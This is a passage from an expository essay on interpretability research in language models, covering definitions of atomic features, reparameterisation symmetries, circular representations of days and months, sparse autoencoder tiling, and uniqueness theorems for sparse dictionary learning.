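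A dictionary may also lack a direction for red for the opposite reason. With ten colours and ten kinds of object, it could have 20 directions, one for each colour and each kind, and a red car would activate two of them. It could instead have 100, one for each pairing, and a red car would activate only one. A penalty based only on the number of active directions favours the larger dictionary, which has no single direction for red.

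Hu and colleagues also define atoms descriptively. In their main definition, a set of directions are atoms for a collection of activations if any two of the directions are nearly orthogonal and every activation is a sum of at most K of them with non-negative weights. If the overlaps between directions are small enough for the chosen K, each activation has only one such sum, and no atom is a sum of K or fewer other atoms in the set. An atom may still be a sum of directions from a different set.

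Applying the causal rule requires an experiment. When Arora and colleagues weakened the neurons for Texas, the model named the capitals of other states, which suggests that the state was a separate part of its representation of the question. For Einstein, one could remove a "German" component and then ask the model about his life. If it got his birthplace wrong but still associated him with relativity, the component would be a causal part of the feature. If all the facts about him went wrong together, the experiment would have found no such part. Red would probably count as non-decomposable under this rule, but its definition can't guarantee this, because the model's red feature might include a component for danger that one could remove without affecting colour.

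The semantic rule concerns only meaning. "Einstein" seems to combine a person, a profession and a nationality, though this is open to dispute, since he would still have been Einstein if he had never studied physics. "Red" implies "coloured", but there seems to be no simpler concept one could add to "coloured" to get "red".

### Complex meanings with their own directions

It is tempting to think that if a feature's meaning is a combination of simpler ones, then its direction must be a sum of theirs. A single neuron is enough to show why this doesn't follow. Suppose a model has directions g for "German" and p for "physicist", with strengths zG and zP that are either 0 or 1, and a neuron that computes

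ReLU(zG + zP − 1.5)

The neuron's activation is 0.5 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The neuron can add its output along any direction e, so the activation vector for a German physicist is g + p + 0.5e. If e is at right angles to both g and p, no weighted sum of g and p equals e, even though its meaning is exactly the intersection of theirs.

Learning a non-decomposable direction can be useful to a model. If g and p are the directions for "German" and "physicist", a linear readout of g + p gives the sum of their separate effects, so it can't produce an extra effect that only the combination has. Idioms are an obvious example, because what follows from "hot dog" isn't the sum of what follows from "hot" and from "dog".

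### The reparameterisation problem

Hu and colleagues raise a problem for rules that rely on the angles between features. Let h be the activation at some layer, and let f be everything that the network computes from it. Choose any invertible matrix A, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes its effect. Now transform the activation and let the rest of the network compensate:

h′ = Ah

f′(z) = f(A⁻¹z)

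For every input, f′(h′) = f(A⁻¹Ah) = f(h), so the network's behaviour is unchanged. But the angles between its features may be different.

The "cat" and "happy" directions from earlier, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), are about 53 degrees apart. The matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) leaves the cat direction where it is and moves the happy direction to (0, 1), at right angles to it. The vector for reading "cat" changes from (1, −0.75) to (1, 0) and gives the same reading as before for every activation. A different matrix could bring the two directions almost together, again without affecting behaviour.

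An invertible linear map A preserves sums. If h = z1a1 + z2a2, then Ah = z1(Aa1) + z2(Aa2), with the same strengths z1 and z2. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which other properties are preserved. A doesn't affect whether one direction is a sum of certain others, or how many dimensions a set of features spans. It preserves angles only if it is a rotation, with or without uniform scaling. Even uniform scaling changes lengths and distances. An SAE's reconstruction error is a squared distance, so the dictionary that minimises it can change with A, even though any given dictionary has an exact counterpart after the map is applied.

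The statistical rule also depends on the angle between directions, because Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts. Suppose the strengths of "cat" and "happy" vary evenly between 0 and 1, independently of each other. If their directions are at right angles, the rule splits the pair into two parts. If the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the activations fill a slanted parallelogram, and no rotation makes the coordinates independent. The rule then counts the pair as one irreducible feature, although the network may behave exactly as before.

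### How much freedom real transformers have

Hu and colleagues allow the rest of the network to change in whatever way is needed to undo A, but in a real transformer only the weights can change. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that, without normalisation, changing the weights would be enough to undo any invertible A in the residual stream, because the matrices that absorb a rotation could also absorb A.

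As noted earlier, normalisation rules this out because it divides by length. Suppose A doubles the first coordinate. The length of (3, 4) grows from 5 to about 7.2, while the length of (0, 4) stays at 4. Normalising and then undoing A makes the first vector 31% too short but leaves the second correct, and no single matrix can correct this for every input. Rotations still work, and so does a uniform stretch, which cancels out in the division. Both preserve angles, so the general freedom that Hu and colleagues describe mostly disappears in the residual stream, though a particular model may have some more, for instance in dimensions that no later layer reads.

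LayerNorm's special treatment of the direction (1, 1, ..., 1) can also be removed. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm with linear steps before and after it, which neighbouring matrices can absorb. The rewritten residual stream can be rotated in any way. In an unmodified transformer, however, the same rotation must apply to the whole stream, so angles between directions from different layers are also preserved. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking models, needs an extra matrix in the residual connection to use a different rotation for each block.

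This matters for Hu and colleagues' own experiments. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they decompose the vectors that MLP blocks add to the residual stream, and a general matrix A applied there would not commute with the next normalisation.

Other parts of a transformer allow different transformations. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which matrices one can apply before an elementwise function and compensate for afterwards. For a ReLU, these matrices can only reorder neurons or multiply them by positive numbers. For a sigmoid, which smoothly maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, they can only reorder neurons.

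They also tested this on small image classifiers. They changed one layer, either by swapping and rescaling neurons in a permitted way or by applying a random rotation, and retrained only the later layers. The networks lost much less accuracy after the permitted changes. But the permitted changes can still alter the angles between directions. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, and doubling the first neuron turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are about 53 degrees apart. A ReLU layer therefore has fixed axes but no fixed angles, the opposite of the residual stream.

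Attention has the most freedom. To decide how much one token attends to another, a transformer takes the inner product of two vectors, a query and a key. Yao and colleagues point out that you can transform all the queries by any invertible matrix and compensate in the keys without changing the inner products. Rotary position encoding, which many models use, reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Their example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding tokens according to the angles between keys. It could discard different tokens in two models that behave identically.

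Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its angles are facts about it whatever other weights would have done. But they argue that where the architecture doesn't fix the angles, researchers have to show that the same geometry appears across training runs before treating it as more than a fact about one run.

### Choosing an inner product

Another response is to replace the ordinary inner product with one that suits the features. A general inner product has the form

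⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀSy

where S is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The ordinary inner product has the identity matrix as S. For "cat" and "happy", the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125) makes the two directions orthogonal without moving them. Multiplying the cat direction by this matrix gives (1, −0.75), which is its reading vector.

An inner product therefore also connects the vector that reads a feature with the direction that writes it. Yao and colleagues prove that no conversion from reading vectors to writing directions stays consistent under every invertible A. Researchers who steer a model with a probe's weights, or measure the angle between a probe and a steering vector, are choosing an inner product, usually the ordinary one.

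*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes Park and colleagues' causal inner product, which makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values gives a well-defined output. For example, a noun's language and number can vary separately, as in "cat", "cats", "chat" and "chats". One version of the inner product uses the inverse covariance of the vectors that turn a model's final activation into scores for each token.

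This gives orthogonality a meaning, but orthogonality is weak evidence that the model represents the concepts separately. Yao and colleagues cite Golechha and colleagues, who object that directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, and that whitening, which rescales data to vary equally in all directions, can also produce orthogonality.

Hu and colleagues instead derive an "atomic" inner product from the dictionary itself:

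S = (DDᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of D are the candidate atoms. If there are as many atoms as dimensions and the atoms are linearly independent, this formula makes them all orthogonal. It would do the same for randomly chosen directions, so orthogonality here is not evidence that the atoms are the right ones.

When there are more atoms than dimensions, the atoms can't all be orthogonal. For the three spokes at 120 degrees, the formula changes the inner product of each pair from −1/2 to −1/3, but it also reduces each direction's inner product with itself from 1 to 2/3, so the angles are still 120 degrees. In general, an atom's inner product with itself under the formula averages the number of dimensions divided by the number of atoms. One of Hu and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B has 96 times as many atoms as dimensions, so this average is about 0.01. The inner products between different atoms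 shrink with it. Because the definition as written doesn't divide by the atoms' lengths, a larger dictionary can seem to have better-separated atoms even when the angles between them are no wider.

### Atoms of a model and human concepts

A model's atoms need not match basic human concepts. Hu and colleagues compared the two using HowNet, a database in which experts describe words using about 2,500 basic meanings, or sememes. They trained SAEs on every layer of three language models and recorded which HowNet entries activated each atom. They compared these lists with the entries for each of 2,135 sememes.

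Their measure, F1, combines precision P (the share of an atom's entries that belong to the sememe) with recall R (the share of the sememe's entries that activate the atom):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a sememe has ten entries and an atom responds to four of them and nothing else, then precision is 1, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.57. A single atom was an almost complete match for only about 1% of sememes. Most sememes needed a combination of more than six atoms.

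Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer components which together make up human concepts. Their result is good evidence that atoms are narrower than sememes, but not that they are simpler in meaning. Adding atoms mainly raised recall, as one would expect from pooling their word lists. Pooling dogs, cats and birds covers most of the category "animal", but this builds a broad concept out of narrower ones, whereas semantic decomposition usually treats "animal" as part of the meaning of "dog".

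The search also drew on almost four million atoms from the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, and enough narrow atoms could cover almost any list of words. Hu and colleagues checked that the match didn't improve when the chosen atoms were spread over more layers. Running the same search on random lists of words would be a more direct test.

### Atomic for a task

Whether a feature has parts can also depend on the task. If the only test of an Einstein feature is whether the model goes on to mention relativity, changing a "German" component might have no effect, and the feature would seem to have no such part. The part may become visible if the test also includes a question about Einstein's birthplace. Engels and colleagues limit their causal claim to particular tasks when they describe circular features as the basic units of computation in arithmetic with days and months.

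Hu and colleagues' atoms are also relative to a collection of activations and a limit K on how many atoms can be active at once. A feature would be atomic in an absolute sense only if it could not be decomposed for any task, collection of texts or dictionary. Failing to split a feature, however many times, would not prove that it is atomic in this sense, though one successful split would disprove it.

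## Irreducible features that need more than one dimension

Researchers can apply the statistical rule to a trained model without deciding in advance what a feature is for. Engels and colleagues (ICLR 2025) also considered a causal definition, but it required a fixed set of prompts. They used the statistical rule to search language models for two-dimensional features that no choice of axes can split.

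### A circle, a cross and a square

Suppose a feature occupies a plane, and call its coordinates a and b after any rotation and shift of the axes. The feature is separable if some choice of axes makes a and b independent, so that their joint probability density is a product:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)

A feature is a mixture if some choice of axes a and b puts a fixed share of its points exactly on the line b = 0 and the rest elsewhere. This is one of two properties that each make a feature reducible.

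Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues turn them into two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

Here I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. It is zero if some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

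The direction v and the offset c define a thin band across the plane, and M is the largest share of points that one band can contain. The square root makes the band's width proportional to the points' typical distance from its centre line, so scaling all the points by the same factor does not change M. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

With ε = 0.1, the two scores for three simple shapes are as follows:

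| Points spread evenly over... | S | M | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| a filled square | 0 | 11% | reducible (separable) |
| a cross of two equal bars | 1 bit | 52% | reducible (mixture) |
| the edge of a circle | infinite (about 2.5 bits on a 40 × 40 grid) | 22% | irreducible |

In the square, you learn nothing about a point's height from its horizontal position. The coordinates aren't independent in the cross, because you can use a point's horizontal position to work out which bar it is on. But a band along one bar contains that whole bar and a small part of the other.

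The circle looks the same after any rotation, so rotating it doesn't make its coordinates independent. If its radius is 1 and the horizontal coordinate is 0.6, the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8. For a perfect circle, this dependence makes the mutual information between the coordinates infinite, but Engels and colleagues estimate it by sorting points into a grid, which gives a finite number. The band that captures the most points lies just inside the edge and covers an arc of 79 degrees.

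Seven isolated points around a circle, one for each day of the week, are harder to classify. They are a mixture by the exact definition, because a line through any two of them misses the other five. But their mixture index is only 29%, so their scores are much closer to those of a circle than those of a cross. It therefore matters whether a model also uses the space between the days.

### Finding circles in a dictionary

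The search starts from an SAE. If it had only two dictionary directions for a circle, both would have to be active on almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A larger SAE instead learns many directions around the circle and activates a few at a time. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity (the inner product of two unit vectors), so grouping the dictionary directions by similarity should bring the circle's directions together.

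Engels and colleagues grouped about 25,000 directions from one layer of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations using only that cluster's directions, skipping any token that activated none of them. They then plotted these reconstructions along their principal components and calculated both indices for several planes.

Three of the clusters showed days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), these three came 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. The researchers had already picked them out by eye, so the ranking mainly confirms that the scores agree with a human observer. They couldn't tell whether the other high-scoring clusters represented something they had failed to recognise.

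An inspection of about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B again found circles for days and months, but no other obvious cases. Tokens about the weekend fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

### Moving a day around the circle

A model may contain a circle without using it. To test for use, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They counted how often each model ranked the right day or month highest:

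| Model | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has the circles. The interventions therefore used only the other two models.

They fitted a linear map from the five largest principal components of the activation at the starting day's token to a circle, with the seven days evenly spaced around it. To change Monday to Friday, they moved the point on the circle to Friday's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. If the model calculates with this circle, it should now complete "two days from Monday" with Sunday.

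They made 294 such swaps for days and 1,584 for months in each model and compared the model's scores for the old and new answers. In early layers, moving the point worked almost as well as copying the whole layer from a prompt that said "Friday". The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

Moving the point also usually worked better than copying only the five principal components from the other prompt. This comparison is less informative because the five-component control left the rest of the activation unchanged, so traces of Monday could remain there, whereas the circle intervention averaged them away.

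The plane from the dictionary search also worked. Subtracting the new answer's score from the old one's gives a negative number when the model favours the new answer. In layer 8 of Mistral, this difference averaged −2.01 with the dictionary plane and −2.58 with the plane fitted to the task. Two layers earlier, without refitting, the dictionary plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted plane had no effect, at 0.03. This is good evidence that the SAE found something more general than a pattern in the 49 prompts.

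Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions inside and outside the circle, at 100 different angles and up to twice the radius. Mistral's answer depended mostly on the angle, so they concluded that the angle encodes the day. But the plane would also divide into seven wedges if later layers had seven fixed reading vectors in it, one for each day, and the model answered with the day whose vector gave the largest reading. The experiment shows that position in the plane determines the answer, but not that the model treats the angle as a continuous quantity.

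### Between Tuesday and Wednesday

Inputs that fall between two days provide a better test of continuity. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggested that if a model represented midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would favour one continuous feature over a collection of separate ones. Engels and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral with phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early version of each day lay closer to the previous day on the circle, and the late version closer to the next. They found a similar pattern with "morning" and "evening". They plotted these activations but didn't test whether the small shifts affect the model's answers.

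Steering offers a causal test. If the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre and far from every day. A path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 steps for each. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and did the same for the months.

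The model's probabilities moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but along the straight line they jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it produces without intervention. For days, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line; for months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

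Part of this result follows from the method. The curve from Monday to Thursday runs through the actual averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so those answers should appear in that order. The experiment also grouped activations by the correct answer and used a late layer, where little processing remains before the output.

The reverse experiment avoids the first of these problems. Wurgaft and colleagues started from a smooth path through the model's natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the fitted curve. These activations followed the curve fairly well, with an R² of 0.77 for days, compared with 0.42 for a straight line (1 would be a perfect match). This suggests that the model can use positions between the days, although its output there is a shifting set of probabilities for the usual seven names. The result doesn't show whether a model would report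 a mixture of two inputs.

### No direction in the plane is primitive

Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle centred on the origin, so that each has a direction. Adding the directions for Monday and Wednesday gives 1.25 times the direction for Tuesday. Tuesday is therefore a sum of its neighbours:

Tuesday = 0.80 × (Monday + Wednesday)

By the same calculation, Monday is 0.80 times the sum of Sunday and Tuesday. Each day is a scaled sum of its two neighbors, and there is no reason to call any day more basic than the rest. One could instead write every day as a weighted sum of two perpendicular axes, but any perpendicular pair would work equally well.

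The smallest unit that doesn't depend on such a choice is the whole plane. A feature can therefore be non-decomposable without having a direction of its own, so showing that a model has indivisible features doesn't show that it has privileged directions. Anthropic's update makes the same argument about continuous features, where each point on the feature defines a ray from the origin with a fixed meaning, but none of these rays is privileged.

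### Curves that bend through more dimensions

In GPT-2, the circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, because the first measures how strongly the feature is active. Across all three components, the points form something like a cone. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) removed this variation in strength from Mistral's activations and plotted the day and month loops in three dimensions. The loops weave up and down, which the two-dimensional plots had hidden.

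Shapes like this are manifolds, smooth curves or surfaces that can bend through a space with more dimensions than their own. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because one number gives a position on it, but drawing it requires a plane. Modell and colleagues propose a theory in which a feature is a set of possible values with distances between them. In this theory, an atomic feature has only one value, so it can be present or absent but can't vary in kind.

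Bending a circular feature into more dimensions may make it more useful to later layers. If the days of the week lie on a flat circle, their inner product with any reading vector rises and falls once around the circle, so no reading vector can respond to Wednesday and give zero for the other six days. More dimensions make this possible, so a single matrix can compute more functions of the day.

Colours seem to form a loop as well. Modell and colleagues gave sentences about objects of different colours to an OpenAI model that converts text into vectors. The vectors lay roughly around a loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. This suggests that red is only a position on a curve in that model. However, Modell and colleagues had first removed colours with low saturation, which might otherwise have filled the middle of the loop.

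The most thorough study of how a model uses such a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which receives tokens and not letters, counts characters to predict when a line of fixed-width text will end. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 characters and found that the averages follow a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

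The model stores the count along a curve rather than a single direction, even though a linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985. Removing the six dimensions made the model worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. Replacing the position within those dimensions with the average position for a different count changed whether the model started a new line.

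### The tiling reply

One-dimensional features can also describe all these results. If there are enough directions along a curve, each needs to cover only a short stretch of it. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features that do this for the character count. For example, one is active at about 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and their weighted sums reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

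The number of directions used to tile a perfect circle is arbitrary, because adding another always reduces the error a little. If only one direction can be active at a time, four evenly spaced directions leave 18% of the points' squared length unexplained, eight leave 5%, and 24 leave 0.6%. By contrast, if the data consisted of seven isolated points, seven directions would reproduce them perfectly and an eighth would add nothing.

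Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on an artificial circle and found that the training loss kept falling until the SAEs used dozens of directions. This could be one cause of feature splitting, and it could also waste much of a dictionary. In one of their simulations, an SAE with 100 million directions used most of them on a single common manifold and captured only 3 million features. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, as it does in GPT-2's cones, the SAEs stopped adding directions early. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real models.

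SAEs trained on language models do seem to tile. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs used many more directions for each curve than the curve has dimensions, and these directions overlapped. Ideally, a small fixed group of directions would span the space around each curve and be active at every point on it. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the decade and others to the final digit, with activity that repeated every ten years.

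This shows how SAEs describe a manifold, but it is weak evidence that the model computes with the tiles, because SAE training rewards tiling regardless of how the model computes. Gurnee and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. Their count features reappeared in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split further by line width. If the choice of tiles were entirely arbitrary, we would expect the tiles to shift from one dictionary to another.

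Their study also contains the best evidence for treating the curve as a whole. To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the current count with the line's width, each of which has its own curve. Certain attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) apply a matrix that rotates one curve onto the other with a fixed offset, so the match is strongest when a particular number of characters remains. One can also describe this operation as a long list of interactions between pairs of tiles, and Gurnee and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent. The rotation is a much shorter description, and it doesn't depend on where the tiles begin and end.

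Even if one prefers tiles, their directions aren't primitive in the sense of being irreplaceable, because on a continuous curve each one is close to a weighted sum of its neighbours' directions, as Tuesday's was. If the tiles were stable across training methods as well as dictionary sizes, that would be a reason to think some positions on the curve are special, but they would still be positions on a larger unit.

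Nobody knows how many features have this form. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds ubiquitous, but the examples they looked at first, such as age, temperature and colour, vary continuously. They also give a reason why Engels and colleagues may have found so few. In a test on days, colours and temperature, with only three directions per manifold, cosine similarity failed to group the directions that belonged to the same manifold, while statistics on which directions are active together succeeded. When applied to a whole dictionary, these statistics recovered several known manifolds and one that nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

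## Why a sparse description can be unique

The tiles on a curve depend partly on the size of the dictionary. But if a model's features are separate from one another and only a few are active at once, there may be only one short way to describe its activations. This would give the descriptive rule a definite answer, and it is the main theoretical argument for atomic features.

### Turning the axes

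Suppose a model has two features with perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and usually only one of them is active. Most activations then lie on one of the two axes. On axes turned by 45 degrees, along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the same activations have different coordinates:

| Active features | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| the first only | 2, 0 | 1.41, −1.41 |
| the second only | 0, 3 | 2.12, 2.12 |
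| both | 2, 3 | 3.54, 0.71 |

If 90 of 100 activations have one of the two features active and 10 have both, describing them takes 110 nonzero numbers on the original axes and 200 on the turned ones. It also takes about 200 at any other angle, except for quarter turns, which only swap or reverse the axes.

If both features were always active, every set of axes would take two numbers per activation, and counting would favour none of them. With strengths that follow bell curves of equal width, the points would form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. (Strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1 would fill a square, whose sides would still reveal the axes, but not because of sparsity.)

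In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) found a similar difference in trained networks. They generated data from hidden variables, scrambled them with a nonlinear function, and trained networks to classify the results. Networks with as many outputs as hidden variables recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear mixture, whether or not the variables were sparse. But in such a mixture, each output can respond to several variables. The outputs matched single variables only when the variables were sparse and the outputs couldn't be negative.

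### How much overlap is allowed

When there are more features than dimensions, their directions overlap, and an activation might have two equally short descriptions. Whether this can happen depends on the dictionary's coherence μ, the largest overlap between any two of its directions. If at most K features are active at once, each activation has only one description whenever

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

To see why, suppose an activation is a weighted sum of K unit directions and also a different weighted sum of K. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves at most 2K directions that add up to zero:

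v1d1 + v2d2 + ... + v2Kd2K = 0

If we number them so that v1 is the largest weight in absolute value and take the inner product of both sides with d1, the d1 term gives v1, because d1 has length one. The other 2K − 1 terms are each at most μ|v1| in size, so their sum is at most (2K − 1)μ|v1| in size. If the bound holds, this is less than |v1|, so they can't cancel v1, and the two descriptions must be the same.

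Hu and colleagues apply this bound to their atomic inner product. Where an atom's inner product with itself is only 0.01, the proof needs a bound 100 times smaller.

The bound becomes strict quickly as K grows. In a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions, the coherence can't be much below 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so the bound also requires a minimum number of dimensions:

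| Active features K | Overlap must be below | Angle must be above | Dimensions needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 70.5° | 9 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 87.0° | 360 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 89.4° | 9,800 |

One SAE that Peng and colleagues trained has 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions, with 128 directions active at a time. Even if its directions were random, their largest overlap would be about 0.1, which guarantees a unique description only when at most five directions are active.

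The bound is strict because it covers the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as possible and has the right sign to help cancel v1. A more exact condition uses the spark, the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that can add up to zero with nonzero weights. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that descriptions with at most K active directions are unique if the spark is greater than 2K. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a spark of 4,097, which allows K to be as large as 2,048. An invertible matrix can change the coherence of a dictionary but not its spark, so uniqueness based on the spark also avoids the reparameterisation problem.

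*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* also cites a looser coherence condition, μ < 1/(K − 1), but the three spokes at 120 degrees are a counterexample. For K = 2, the condition allows any overlap below 1, and the spokes' overlap is 0.5. Yet a1 has two descriptions, because it equals −a2 − a3. If strengths can't be negative, every point in the plane has a unique description, even though the spokes still fail the stricter bound.

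A unique description can still be hard for the next layer to read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that there is a gap between recovering sparse features by any method and recovering them with inner products alone, although a layer can make an exponential number of features accessible this way if few enough are active.

### Finding the dictionary as well

So far, we have assumed that the dictionary is known, but researchers have to find it from the activations.

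Uniqueness is easy to show if only one feature is active at a time. The activations then lie on M lines through the origin, one for each feature, and any other dictionary of M directions that describes them using one direction at a time must have a direction along each line. With two active features, the activations lie in planes. If "tree" sometimes occurs with "sidewalk" and sometimes with "car", the planes for these two pairs meet in a line, which gives the direction for "tree".

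Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. Suppose the true dictionary's spark is greater than 2K and the data are varied enough. Then any dictionary of the same size that rebuilds the data exactly, using K directions per sample, matches the true one except for the order and scaling of its directions. One version of the theorem uses K + 1 random samples for every possible set of K features, or about 2 × 10²⁵ samples when 8 of 4,096 features are active. That many are enough, but probably far more than necessary, since Peng and colleagues recovered many features from artificial data of this kind with about a billion samples.

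### Theorem 1

Peng and colleagues also consider competing dictionaries of other sizes. Their postulate is that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K out of M directions, with non-negative strengths. They define a dictionary of size m and description length k as a set of m unit directions together with a rule that gives each input its strengths, at most k of which are above zero. The directions must also satisfy

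‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of numbers v with at most 2k nonzero entries. The columns of B are the directions, and γ is a fixed constant between 0 and 1. This is a stronger version of the spark condition, because it requires clearly different descriptions to give clearly different activations.

The theorem also needs a richness condition. Every set of K features must occur together, and their strengths must vary enough that they don't all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. With K = 2, the strengths of "sidewalk" and "tree" can't always be in one of a few fixed ratios.

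If the postulate and the richness condition both hold, then for any dictionary that describes every activation exactly:

- its description length is at least K;
- if it has M directions and description length K, it is the atomic dictionary, apart from the order of the directions;
- if it has fewer than M directions, its description length is at least 2K.

Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. With a very small vocabulary, this person might invent the word "sidewalktree", which keeps the vocabulary small and shortens the description of the usual view. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would have to use both words together. If s and t are the directions for "sidewalk" and "tree", the two invented words are s + t and −s, which add up to t. A sidewalk on its own would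 need a third word, because no non-negative combination of s + t and −s gives s. The two ordinary words "sidewalk" and "tree" can describe all three scenes.

The proof starts with any set of K atoms, whose strengths can vary in infinitely many ways. A competing dictionary has only finitely many groups of k directions, so by richness, one of these groups must be able to produce every combination of the K atoms. This means k is at least K. If k equals K, the group spans the same space as the atoms. Intersecting such spaces gives the individual atoms, just as intersecting the two planes gave "tree".

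For smaller dictionaries, Peng and colleagues link each atom to the competing directions needed to rebuild it. If k is less than 2K, any K atoms have links to fewer than 2K directions between them. But any group of up to 2K atoms must have links to at least as many directions as it has atoms, because the atoms are linearly independent. They prove that these two facts about small groups make it possible to pair every atom with a direction of its own, so the competing dictionary can't be smaller after all. (They used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide computer-checked proofs.)

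The theorem allows other dictionaries that describe the activations almost as briefly as the atomic one. For example, one could replace t with t − 0.5s, scaled to length one. An input with only a tree is then a weighted sum of this new direction and s. The new dictionary is the same size, but some inputs need one more direction, so its description length is K + 1. The atomic dictionary is therefore unique because it gives the shortest description.

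Much smaller dictionaries have to pay far more than double. Peng and colleagues also show that, for almost every choice of atomic directions in d dimensions,

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − m)/M

In 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary with 1% fewer directions than atoms would need at least 42 active at once, and one with 10% fewer would need at least 411.

### The recovery principle

Nobody knows how many atoms a real model has, and SAEs may be much too small to contain them all. According to the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, an SAE that is too small still learns the most common atoms, rather than compromises between atoms, as long as its description length is right and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible.

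Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m directions recovers every atom for which

p_i ≥ C T(m)

The constant C doesn't depend on m or M. An atom counts as recovered if one of the SAE's directions is close to it and is active on nearly the same inputs.

A dictionary of the m most common atoms makes errors only on inputs with rarer atoms, so its average error is at most K times T(m). The trained SAE's error can be larger only by a constant factor. If an atom is common compared with this error, the SAE must accurately reconstruct most of the inputs that contain it. The SAE's directions must then span nearly the same spaces as the atoms, and, as before, intersecting these spaces gives the atom.

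The guarantee is weak. Suppose the atoms' frequencies are a constant times 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Then T(m) is roughly that constant divided by m. If C were 1, the theorem would guarantee recovery of only the 100 most common atoms for an SAE with 10,000 directions, and only the 1,000 most common for one with a million. If frequencies fall more slowly than 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the theorem gives no useful guarantee. In simulations, Peng and colleagues' SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

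The principle makes the theory testable. Features that occur often in a small SAE should reappear in larger ones, and SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that occur often in both sets of texts.

### Parents and children

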